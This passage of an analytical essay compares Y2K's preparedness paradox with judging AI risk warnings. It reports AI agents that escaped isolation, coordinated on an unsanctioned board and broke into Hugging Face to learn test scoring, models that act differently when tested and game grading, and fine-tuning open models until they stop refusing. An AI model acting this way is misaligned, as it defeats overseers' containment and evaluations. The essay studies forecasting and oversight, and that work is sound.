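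A proper evaluation would take a sample of systems and record what each repair cost, what fault it fixed, what a failure would have cost and whether the owner would soon have replaced the system anyway. The federal government would have been a good place to start, because its records are public and it spent more than $8 billion. But some agencies, including the Department of the Interior, had not tracked their costs. Interior said nobody had ever required it to.

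## How people judge disasters that were prevented

Without a proper evaluation, most people could judge the Y2K effort only by its result, a quiet New Year. The preparedness paradox predicts that they would conclude the danger had never been serious. People usually support this prediction with anecdotes, often about Y2K. But several researchers have tested parts of it, and their best-established finding is evidence against it.

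### Good results make decisions look good

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man of 55 with a heart condition could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8 per cent of patients. His physician went ahead with the operation. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

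Over seven such pairs, the version with the good result scored 0.70 higher on average. The true bias may be larger, because each student saw both versions and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* by showing each of 692 people online only one version of the heart case. The gap was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. It was still 0.64 among people who said the outcome should not count.

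Outcome bias predicts nearly the opposite of the preparedness paradox. The rollover went well, so people who judge a decision by its outcome should think better of the decision to repair than it deserved. The bias would count against the repairs only if people saw the $100 billion cost, rather than the uneventful rollover, as the outcome.

Hindsight bias fits the paradox better. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff in which people who learned how a story ended overestimated how likely others would have thought that ending. The same error would make a quiet New Year seem to have been likely all along, and Bennett's 40 per cent chance of a grid failure would look foolish. But hindsight bias would have this effect whether or not anybody had repaired anything. The paradox is the narrower claim that people overlook the precautions when they explain the result, and Fischhoff's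 experiment did not test that.

Baron and Hershey also found, in experiments with monetary gambles, that students judged a choice more favorably when they learned that the rejected option had turned out badly. If this carries over to Y2K, people would have valued the repairs more if they could have seen how the same night went in a United States that had not made them.

Baron and Hershey point out that judging a decision by its result can be reasonable when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. Most newspaper readers were in that position in January 2000. They had never seen a payroll program's code, and the uneventful date change was some of the best evidence they had.

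### Escapes by luck

A near-miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. They rated the manager with the near-miss about as highly as the successful one. In further studies, people who knew about a near-miss chose a riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

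The effect can also go the other way. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about evacuating for a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. In *Close encounters*, Dillon gives the example of a few trees that happen to save a house from a mudslide. The owner may conclude that the house is safe or that it was nearly destroyed.

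This research applies only partly to Y2K, because repaired programs did not escape failure by chance. A bank that has corrected its dates is right to feel safer, unlike the owner of the house, whose trees may not hold next time. The research does apply to the wind-shear alarms that failed at the rollover, and to any company that left a serious fault unrepaired and was lucky.

The result about framing is useful to officials who want people to stay careful, but they cannot use it to determine which description is true. Describing a trivial hazard as a disaster that almost happened would presumably make people more cautious too.

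### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) used election results rather than questionnaires, covering more than 3,000 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared the vote for the president's party with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each county over the previous three years. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost their crops in a disaster, and preparedness included flood control.

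Where relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. Its estimated effect was slightly negative, and the margin of error rules out a gain larger than about a sixth of that from the same increase in relief. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run.

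The preparedness paradox would explain this. A farmer who receives a cheque knows what life would be like without it, but nobody sees the flood that a levee prevented. Healy and Malhotra listed this among several possible reasons but did not test it directly. Another of their results is some evidence against it. Voters rewarded direct payments to individuals but gave no detectable reward for collective relief, such as clearing debris, even though its benefits are easy to see. Voters may simply prefer cheques to public works. The reward for relief also may not hold everywhere, since *Money Isn't Everything*, a study of Brazil, found that aid after disasters did little to raise political trust.

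In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) doubted that voters were indifferent to prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Strong majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for putting prevention first was 0.80 among people who had just read arguments for it, while average support for putting relief first was 0.61 among people who had just read arguments for that. The gap was only slightly smaller among people who had read the arguments for both, whose average support was 0.72 for prevention and 0.55 for relief.

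Survey respondents can say that prevention matters without giving anything up for it, and this sample was not random. But Gilens and colleagues also found that American ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. They suggest that voters fail to reward prevention because they rarely hear about it, whereas relief follows an event already in the news. Politicians may make this worse by misjudging what voters want. In a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which Gilens and colleagues cite, state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention.

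According to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), two other political scientists, Bechtel and Mannino, also attributed opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information about its advantages, not to a lack of experience with disasters. When they asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, the median share for preparedness was 48 per cent.

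This is good evidence against the idea that people dislike paying for prevention. It is much weaker evidence against the preparedness paradox, because these surveys were mostly about future disasters, and someone can support flood defences while thinking that Y2K was a hoax.

### When people know that prevention worked

*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023), an experiment in Malawi, comes closer to a direct test. It surveyed 810 people in 36 villages in a region that floods almost every year. Each person chose six times between two imaginary candidates for parliament who had dealt with a recent flood. The descriptions randomly varied whether the candidate had put a lot of work into a disaster plan and, separately, whether the plan had limited the damage, among other details.

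The villagers gave more credit for work on relief than for work on preparedness. But when a plan had limited the damage, they valued it about as much as effective relief, which in this experiment meant donating funds to the village. Hartmann concluded that voters value prevention but expect it to fail. The results suggested that this expectation could change, because people who happened to see more successful plans during the interview gave more credit for work on preparedness.

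So people can appreciate prevention when they know it worked. Hartmann gave the villagers that knowledge, and nobody could do the same for the public after Y2K. The flood also happened in every version, so the villagers judged a disaster that planning had reduced, not one it had prevented. A more direct test would give everyone the same evidence about a danger to a town, then tell only half of them that precautions had kept the town safe. If the paradox holds, that half should rate the original danger lower than the other half does.

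### The epidemic nobody sees

*Mechanics of Pandemics*, a paper on how epidemics spread, gives a clear account of how the paradox could arise. If a disease puts many patients in hospital, officials have to keep infections very low to stop the hospitals from overflowing. Most people will then not know anybody who is ill. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 is ill at any time and that everyone knows 150 people. The chance of knowing a patient is

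1 − 0.9999^150 ≈ 1.5%

In an appendix, *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026) goes too far in describing the paradox as structurally inevitable. People will lack first-hand evidence of the danger, as the paper argues, but they can also read about hospitals in places that acted later.

Epidemiologists can also estimate what would have happened without the precautions, because they can measure how fast infections grew beforehand. If each patient infects R₀ others, and officials act one generation of infections too late, the share of later cases that the delay caused is

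1 − e^(−(R₀ − 1))

This is 63 per cent when each patient infects two others, and 86 per cent when each infects three. Y2K had no growth curve of this kind, because most date faults took effect on a particular day and did not spread from machine to machine.

Evidence of the paradox from the pandemic itself is harder to interpret. *Experience and Health-Related Behavior in Times of the Corona Crisis in Germany* reports a survey of 570 people. Over several weeks, respondents came to see the pandemic as less severe and themselves as less vulnerable, and from the third week they reported taking fewer precautions. The paradox would produce this pattern, but so would fatigue or a real fall in infections.

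### What people remember of Y2K

About a year before the rollover, 59 per cent of Americans in a Time and CNN poll said they were somewhat or very concerned about Y2K, according to Newsday. The poll cannot show whether they later thought that programmers had fixed a real problem or that nothing had been wrong. To find out, a pollster would have had to ask the same people again in 2000.

Early press coverage recorded both reactions. The Washington Post's headline on 1 January was "Y2K bug has no bite so far", which allowed for later problems. Scientific American's *Y2What?* described the rollover as a "mega non-event" and reported record traffic on websites that had told people to stockpile food and petrol. Many visitors wanted to know how they had been "taken in". Their complaint was fair, since those sites had prepared them for a collapse that never came, but readers of survivalist websites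 were hardly typical of the public.

The magazine also reported the officials' reply that they had averted the problem. It then asked readers, "Was it all hype? Was a real problem averted?" This wording makes it easy to miss that the answer to both questions was "partly."

Twenty years later, Loeb wrote in Newsday that people who remembered Y2K at all mostly remembered it as a joke. That may well be right, but he cited no survey. His article and the one in The Conversation both argued that the repairs had worked, so not every published account treated Y2K as a joke.

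### Whether Y2K taught people to ignore warnings

People often claim that Y2K made the public, or officials, dismiss later warnings. None of the experiments, election studies and surveys described above measured this. To support the claim, a researcher would have to show that people who saw Y2K as a false alarm took later warnings less seriously than similar people who did not. The researcher would also need to know what both groups thought of experts before 2000, because people who already distrusted experts would probably have dismissed both Y2K and later warnings.

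Hurricanes are a loose comparison. In 1996, some people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead, and Hurricane Fran threatened them later. According to Dillon, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect and did not find one. The needless evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran.

That is mildly reassuring, but people on that coast know that hurricanes are real and that forecasters sometimes get the track wrong. Y2K happened once, and few people had any experience to judge it by. The near-miss experiments give some reason to expect people to become complacent after an escape. Newswise reported that both risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after near-misses involving floods or hurricanes.

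In 2021, Gilens and colleagues found strong support for prevention, so it is unlikely that Y2K turned Americans against precautions in general. Their finding doesn't show whether some people became more suspicious of warnings about computers.

### When the paradox protects a bad forecast

Those who had warned about Y2K, repaired systems or paid for the work had good reason to believe that it had been necessary. According to Newsday, Koskinen testified in early 2000 that he knew no one working on Y2K who doubted that they had avoided a major risk of systemic failure. These people had seen faults that outsiders had not, so their opinion deserves some weight. But they had also worked on the problem for years, so few of them were likely to think the effort had been a waste of time.

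Outcome bias and the near-miss experiments are further reasons for caution, because both suggest that people will judge a project too favorably when no disaster follows, even if the project was unnecessary.

People who did nothing can make the same mistake. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, an essay on a personal website, imagines one civilisation that deflects asteroids and another that ignores them. If no asteroid strikes, both decide that their policy was a success. If one does strike the civilisation that ignored them, nobody there survives to admit the error. Y2K also left both sides feeling vindicated, but most firms that had wrongly ignored the date fault would have survived to complain about it. The scarcity of complaints is therefore evidence that few firms had made that mistake.

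The paradox turns into an excuse when a forecaster would count any result as a success. A disaster would have proved the warning right, and a quiet night proves that people listened to it. Probability theory does not allow this, because what someone believes beforehand must equal the average of what they would believe after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is:

P(serious) = P(disaster) × P(serious | disaster) + P(quiet) × P(serious | quiet)

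Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the danger is serious or slight. The forecaster expects a disaster with a probability of 20 per cent, even after the repairs, and would be 95 per cent sure that the danger was serious if one happened. Then

0.50 = 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × P(serious | quiet)

and a quiet night must lower the forecaster's belief to 39 per cent. If the forecaster had expected the repairs to work and put the chance of disaster at 2 per cent, belief would fall only to 49 per cent. That is a perfectly good position, but it is not open to somebody who spent 1999 saying that disaster was likely. A forecaster cannot predict that the repairs will fail and then cite their success as proof of having been right.

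Marcoccia forecast that the utilities' delays would cause major disruptions. If their repairs prevented those disruptions, the utilities had not started too late, and he was wrong about the delays however great the original danger was. Bennett's forecast was for an unrepaired grid, so successful repairs don't refute it, but it remains untested.

*Mechanics of Pandemics* suggests countering the paradox by presenting the absence of illness as the sign of a successful intervention. This is sound advice if the intervention worked, but it makes the problem worse because an official could say the same after a useless measure that happened to be followed by a healthy winter, and the public would have no way to tell the difference.

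The argument that Y2K repairs prevented failures is much stronger when it includes a particular fault and some evidence of what that fault does. The small merchants who ignored their software upgrade charged shoppers twice, so it is reasonable to say that the upgrade saved other merchants from doing the same. The claim that repairs saved the electricity grid needs the same kind of evidence, from a plant that stopped in a test or an unrepaired one that failed, because the lights might have stayed on without the repairs.

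## Judging AI risk warnings when mitigation may have worked

Writers who compare artificial intelligence with Y2K mostly start from their verdict on Y2K, and those who remember a false alarm see another one in AI. Smith (2026) made this charge in the title of *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, and wrote in the subtitle that the country should modernise "but safely". Noll (2026), in *Do I Worry about AI?*, listed "the Y2K crisis" among past sensations and blamed people's readiness to scare themselves. Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, linked to an earlier column that called AI doom a package of Y2K, climate change and COVID. Strom accused AI companies of spreading fear to build a cartel, much as people once accused salesmen of inventing Y2K. But Strom still thought AI had real dangers, such as totalitarian control of information.

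Others remember Y2K as a danger that people averted. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, presented the repairs as a model for keeping AI under human control and took most of its evidence from Thomas. In *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, Bryan (2026) expected AI safety to face the same preparedness paradox as Y2K. In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It’s Real*, the columnist Peggy Noonan accepted the popular view of Y2K as a scare but thought the danger from AI was real.

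At most, Y2K shows that informed people can overestimate a technical danger or fix one in time, and neither is evidence about AI. Longer lists of failed predictions have the same weakness. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names the population bomb and peak oil among imminent catastrophes that never occurred. Such a list cannot separate dangers that were never serious from dangers that people dealt with, which is also what people dispute about Y2K.

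In *New Initials, Old Issues*, the historian Zachary Loeb (2026) calls Y2K a challenge that people met, but says we cannot learn from it whether AI will end the world. He draws a more modest lesson, that a small cost-saving measure can become part of infrastructure. American data standards of 1968 and 1971 allowed two-digit years, with qualifications that programmers largely ignored, and by the 1990s people who never touched a computer depended on systems that stored years this way. Banks, telephone companies and oil firms are now adopting AI, also to save money. This is the soundest comparison because it does not require AI to resemble a date fault, but it has little bearing on the warnings of catastrophe.

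### A date, a fault, a test and no adversary

Y2K was unusually easy to check. The date and the fault were known, anyone could test a system by setting its clock forward, and nobody was trying to make the repairs fail. One reader of the LessWrong post thought the clock test must have been decisive, because it let people see what would happen to their own systems if they did nothing.

Unlike Y2K, AI risks have no fixed date. Bryan complains that the danger is "perpetually 'five years away'". That is unfair to forecasters who name a year, though they name different years and sometimes change them. Many AI risks also have no known fault to correct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that the inner workings of large language models "remain a mystery" and that "we don't even know what their objectives are". Bryan adds that nobody wanted the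 date fault, whereas companies are making AI more powerful on purpose. Companies also have to redo their safety work for each new model, while a payroll program corrected for Y2K stayed corrected.

AI systems can be tested for dangerous behavior, but the results are less conclusive than those from setting a computer's clock forward to 2000. A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may then behave differently, which a payroll program cannot do. Someone who wants a weapon will also look for a way around each safeguard, and a year without an attack may mean only that nobody competent tried.

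| | Y2K | Biological misuse of AI | Loss of control over AI | Weak cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known date | Yes | No | No | Only for the planned switch |
| Known fault | Yes | Partly: knowledge that helps doctors can help attackers | No | Yes, to those who found it |
| Repeatable test | Yes | Partly, with harmless stand-in tasks | Partly | Yes, once the method is public |
| Adversary | No | Yes | Possibly the system itself | Yes |

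### What Amodei told the Senate

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, testified at the same hearing as Russell, on 25 July 2023. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said that AI tools at the time could supply some of it, "albeit incompletely and unreliably".

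According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he then said that extrapolating to the systems expected "in 2 to 3 years" suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would supply "all the missing pieces", so that far more people could mount biological attacks on a large scale.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) gave the same forecast but added "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", which he left out when he spoke. A careful listener could have guessed the condition, since Amodei went on to describe Anthropic's own safeguards and ask for tests of new models, but someone who read only the transcript of his speech would find an unconditional forecast.

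Before any witness spoke, the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, made the forecast sound firmer in his opening remarks. He said that several witnesses had "put the timeline at 2 years" before some of the most severe biological dangers appeared, and that it might be shorter. He left out the three-year end of the range, the phrase "substantial risk" and the condition about guardrails. Bennett had done the reverse in 1998, when he added to Gartner's forecast a condition that its author had not stated.

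The warning is hard to score even in its written form. "Substantial risk" could mean 10 per cent or 60. Amodei did not say whom an AI system would have to help, or how reliably, to count as supplying "all the missing pieces". He only outlined the evidence and offered senators the details in private, which was sensible given the subject but left outsiders unable to check the evidence.

### Evaluations and safeguards since 2023

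The first outside results gave the warning little support. In January 2024 the research institute RAND reported an exercise in which teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The difference in viability between the two groups' plans was not statistically significant.

The models then improved quickly. In results reported in April 2025, expert virologists correctly answered 22 per cent of the questions in their own specialities on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's model o3 scored 44 per cent. The next month Anthropic published results from a trial of its new model, Claude Opus 4, in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

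Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new safeguards on 22 May 2025 because, it said, it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require stronger protection under the company's own policy. Programs called classifiers checked questions and answers in real time and blocked those that might help somebody make a weapon. The company also tightened its security against theft of the model. OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent. It had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the product as highly capable in biology as a precaution. It added automatic monitoring and banned accounts that broke its rules.

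These companies acted just before July 2025, the earlier of Amodei's two deadlines. They acted because they could not rule out the danger, which is a lower standard than showing that it existed.

Good answers on paper also do not make someone good at laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI or with only the internet on tasks that modelled part of the work of making a virus. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, so few that the trial could have missed a real difference. For a typical single task, the researchers estimated that AI users were 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with a plausible range of about 0.75 to 2.6 times.

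By December 2026 both deadlines had passed, and no large biological attack that AI made possible had come to light.

### Which parts events have settled

Amodei was right that the models' biological knowledge would grow quickly. The stronger claim, that they might supply everything an attacker lacks, had not come true for the novices in the laboratory trial by the summer of 2025. That does not refute him, because he described a risk that could take two to three years to arise. To judge his warning fairly as of July 2026, somebody would have to run the same trial with that month's models, which were far more capable.

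The absence of an attack says surprisingly little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups try to make a biological weapon in a decade and that each has a 1 per cent chance of success without AI. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

If AI doubles each group's chance to 2 per cent, the chance of an attack during the decade rises to 18 per cent. The danger to the public would nearly double, but the decade would still pass without an attack 82 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent without AI. Three years without an attack are even weaker evidence. They count strongly only against a prediction that an attack was likely by now, which Amodei did not make.

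Amodei's written testimony described what could happen without guardrails. Anthropic and OpenAI put guardrails on the models they run, so that condition has not been met for those models, but it is closer to being met for others. Amodei had warned that bad actors might build their own AI, steal it, or repurpose open-source models. Anyone can download an openly released model and train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The best open models have trailed the leading closed ones by months rather than years, so some had probably reached the general ability of Claude Opus 4 by 2026, without its classifiers.

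If only the classifiers were preventing an attack, their protection began to weaken when open models reached the same ability. Each further year without an attack is therefore modest evidence that models of that ability are less dangerous than the companies feared, though not evidence about models that nobody has released openly. The evidence would be stronger if anyone knew how many people had tried to carry out an attack.

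### Why a score covers only one branch

The squared gap that graded Bennett's 40 per cent forecast is called the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability q, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then

score = (q − o)²

and lower is better. The rule rewards honesty. Someone who believes that the probability is p but reports q should expect, on average, a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

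which is lowest when q equals p. Exaggerating to get attention costs points, and so does playing a danger down.

A warning like Amodei's needs two probabilities of an attack, one with the safeguards and one without them, but only one of those conditions will occur. The numbers below are invented for a case in which companies adopt the safeguards and no attack follows.

| Forecaster's view | Chance of attack without safeguards | Chance with safeguards | Brier score |
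|---|---|---|---|
| Serious danger, safeguards work | 30% | 3% | 0.0009 |
| Slight danger, safeguards unnecessary | 3% | 3% | 0.0009 |
| Serious danger, safeguards useless | 30% | 30% | 0.09 |

The first two forecasters receive the same score, although they disagree about whether the danger was ever serious. The third, who said that the safeguards would fail, scores worse. The calculation leaves out the second column, so the first forecaster could have written 90 per cent there without changing the score. Bennett's 100 per cent for a power grid that nobody went on repairing belongs in that column.

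Observing more events does not solve this problem, because even a thousand safe outcomes with safeguards don't show what would have happened without them. It helps to test both conditions on a small scale. The laboratory trial did this for access to AI by assigning it at random. A company can do it for safeguards by testing a model with and without its protections, using harmless stand-in tasks in a sealed setting. This is the closest AI equivalent to setting a computer's clock forward to check for Y2K failures. Evaluators can then score a forecast of how much the unprotected model helps, but they still have to estimate how many people would try to use it and how many of those would succeed.

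### "90 percent right"

The political scientist John Mueller thinks AI alarmists have framed their forecasts so that they can never be proved wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) gives the example of the claim that AI has a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. If people are still here in ten years, he writes, the alarmists can say they were "90 percent right". He contrasts them with Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Morgenthau's forecast allowed for no other outcome, and it lost credibility as the years went by.

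Mueller has found a real weakness, but a safe decade would still count slightly against the alarmists. If an alarmist put the risk at 10 per cent and a sceptic put it at 1 per cent, they gave a safe decade probabilities of 90 and 99 per cent. A safe decade would therefore multiply the odds in the sceptic's favour by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so the alarmist would be wrong to claim it as a success. A long record of warnings that did not come true would be stronger evidence. If the same forecaster gave 29 independent warnings of 10 per cent each, and those probabilities were right, the chance that none would come true is less than 5 per cent. Nobody can build up such a record on human extinction, because the first warning to come true would end it.

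His historical examples also support the other side more than he seems to notice. They include chemical weapons, which countries almost never used in the Second World War, and the nuclear weapons of the Cold War. He agrees with a New York Times editorial that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." If restraint prevented those disasters, the danger may have been real and the warnings may have contributed to the restraint.

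Sceptics can be just as vague, but Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, gave a date, forecasting that AI will not kill everyone by 2030. Marcus, who thinks AI is already causing harm, was answering a former AI company employee who had said on television that the species might not be here in five years. If the forecast proves right, that will not show that the former employee was wrong, because "might" allows for survival.

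A common reply to complaints like Mueller's is that people cannot wait until warnings can be refuted. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that wrongly dismissing a catastrophe does far more harm than a false alarm, so people should take worse outcomes seriously at lower probabilities. Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

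The obvious objection to Price's principle is that it would let anyone demand anything by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the objection does not apply to AI, because experts' probability estimates are far from tiny. That is fair as long as the experts are reliable, but Mueller complains that nothing ever tests whether they are. Price's principle is a good reason to take precautions on weak evidence, but not to conclude afterwards that the danger was real. Those who rely on it should be prepared to admit that they may have taken precautions against something that was never going to happen.

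A better answer to Mueller is to test the parts of the warning that could soon be proved wrong. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) do this for recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will speed up its own progress by automating AI research. Many forecasts of explosive change depend on it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but human organisations to limit how fast it changes society. They plan to test repeatedly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first round, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This result counts against the fastest forecasts for now, but acceptances in later rounds would support them.

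Kapoor and his colleagues are not neutral either. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected the transformative effects of AI to take decades. It would be better if people who expect faster change helped choose the tasks and reviewers.

### Writing a warning that people can score

The first step is to state the warning as two probabilities of the same event, one with the mitigation and one without it. In a usable version of Amodei's warning, the event might be an attack with AI help that kills more than 100 people by the end of 2028. The warning would give one probability if companies keep the biological safeguards they had on 1 January 2027, and another if they drop them on that date and nothing else changes. The condition that nothing else changes is needed because companies are most likely to drop safeguards when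 new evidence shows that they don't need them. A forecaster who is asked only what happens "if companies drop the safeguards" might therefore honestly give a low number even while thinking the safeguards essential.

Next, somebody has to record which models had which protections and when, how often the protections blocked a request, how often people got past them, and how much they cost. Many American agencies did not keep such records for Y2K, so nobody can now determine what their spending achieved.

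Both sides should agree on intermediate signs before any appear, but defining them is hard. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that existing definitions of loss of control conflict. They feared this would lead people to raise false alarms over small incidents and miss early signs of large ones. They proposed three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard to end. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction.

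An incident in July 2026 illustrates the use of such a scale. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. These agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. On the Apollo scale this looks like a deviation, far short of a catastrophe. But Butterick (2026), who thinks that science-fiction scenarios distract from realistic policy, conceded in *Big AI to humanity* that AI was already hacking its way out of its container.

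Testifying alongside Amodei three years before the break-in, Russell asked for a mandatory kill switch "if systems break into other computers or replicate themselves". He proposed a rule and gave no probability, so the break-in does not confirm a forecast. People on both sides could have agreed in January 2026 that such a break-in had a 60 per cent chance of happening that year if AI was hard to control, and a 20 per cent chance if it was easy. The break-in would then have tripled the odds that AI was hard to control, and raised an undecided person's estimate from 50 to 75 per cent. Since nobody agreed on numbers beforehand, each side can now choose the ones that suit it.

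Intermediate signs are useful only if small failures come before large ones. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey that sets out to rebut sceptics, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote the argument that AI will probably fail in lesser ways first and that people will learn from those failures. They answer that this is not guaranteed, because nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how an advanced system would fail. They are right that an absence of small failures would give little reassurance if a large one came suddenly. But the break-in was a lesser failure that did come first, which gives some support to the sceptics' claim that small failures will precede large ones, though not to their claim that people will learn from them.

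The order of events also affects how people should count evidence. In November 2026, according to Forbes Australia, the AI researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. The Hugging Face agents seemed to do something like that four months before the speech, so anyone who formed a view partly because of the break-in cannot use it again as confirmation.

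Christiano's warning has a deadline of November 2029, but it doesn't put a number on the risk, define a takeover, or give a separate probability for a world that acts on the warning. If "high" means 30 per cent and a sceptic says 3 per cent, three years without a takeover would lower an undecided person's confidence that Christiano's figure was the better one from 50 to 42 per cent. That would be real evidence against his warning, though it would come nowhere near refuting it.

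The fourth step is to look at systems with less protection. Before releasing an open model in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology, and reported that this version still did worse than o3. The test showed how much the model could do without its safeguards. Comparisons between countries or companies will be less clear because of spillover, which also made Italy hard to interpret. For example, if governments stockpile vaccines or make DNA suppliers check their orders, they also protect people from users of unprotected models. Kapoor and colleagues want much more of this work, which they call resilience and consider the most neglected defence. It may well save more lives than another classifier, but it will make it harder to tell afterwards which measure worked.

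Developers should also publish failures and near-misses, including safeguards that a tester or criminal got past. In biology, a full account of a near-miss could help the next attacker, so a company could give the details to a government laboratory and publish only the date, the model, the safeguard that failed and the severity. That would be enough to count failures, which was one of the hardest things to do after Y2K.

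People with nothing to gain should score the warnings, and both sides should choose them in advance. The officials who judged the Y2K effort a success had mostly led it. AI companies have conflicting interests, because frightening claims about their products can attract both investors and regulators. Safety organisations depend on donors who take the danger seriously, and well-known sceptics have reputations to protect. A panel drawn from insurance, epidemiology or accident investigation would know less about AI but have less reason to care who turned out to be right.

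### The records that laws require

Current rules supply some of these records. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out names, so a scorer may not learn which safeguard failed in which model.

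The law also sets a high threshold. Stix and colleagues note that its critical incidents include loss of control, but under the text of the law this counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in would have to qualify under another heading, which covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way on whether it does. The American Y2K reporting centre also had a threshold, and most failures fell below it.

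A code of practice under the EU's AI Act treats loss of control as a risk that developers must assess and reduce. Developers report serious incidents to the European Commission, which does not have to publish the reports. In 2025, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley, who led the 2023 hearing together, introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy would evaluate how likely such incidents are. Its evaluations would be the closest thing to an official forecast that people could later check against what happened.

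Audits have barely started. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start before they have standards to check against. The companies will also choose and pay the auditors.

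Amodei has argued for starting with disclosure. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* describes his argument that laws such as Senate Bill 53 will produce the evidence legislators need before they can write stricter ones. The article objects that Amodei expects "powerful AI" within one or two years, which is too soon for governments to work through those stages. That is a strong objection to relying on disclosure as the main defence, but a short timeline makes it more urgent to start using disclosure to keep records.

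### A switch that could look unnecessary

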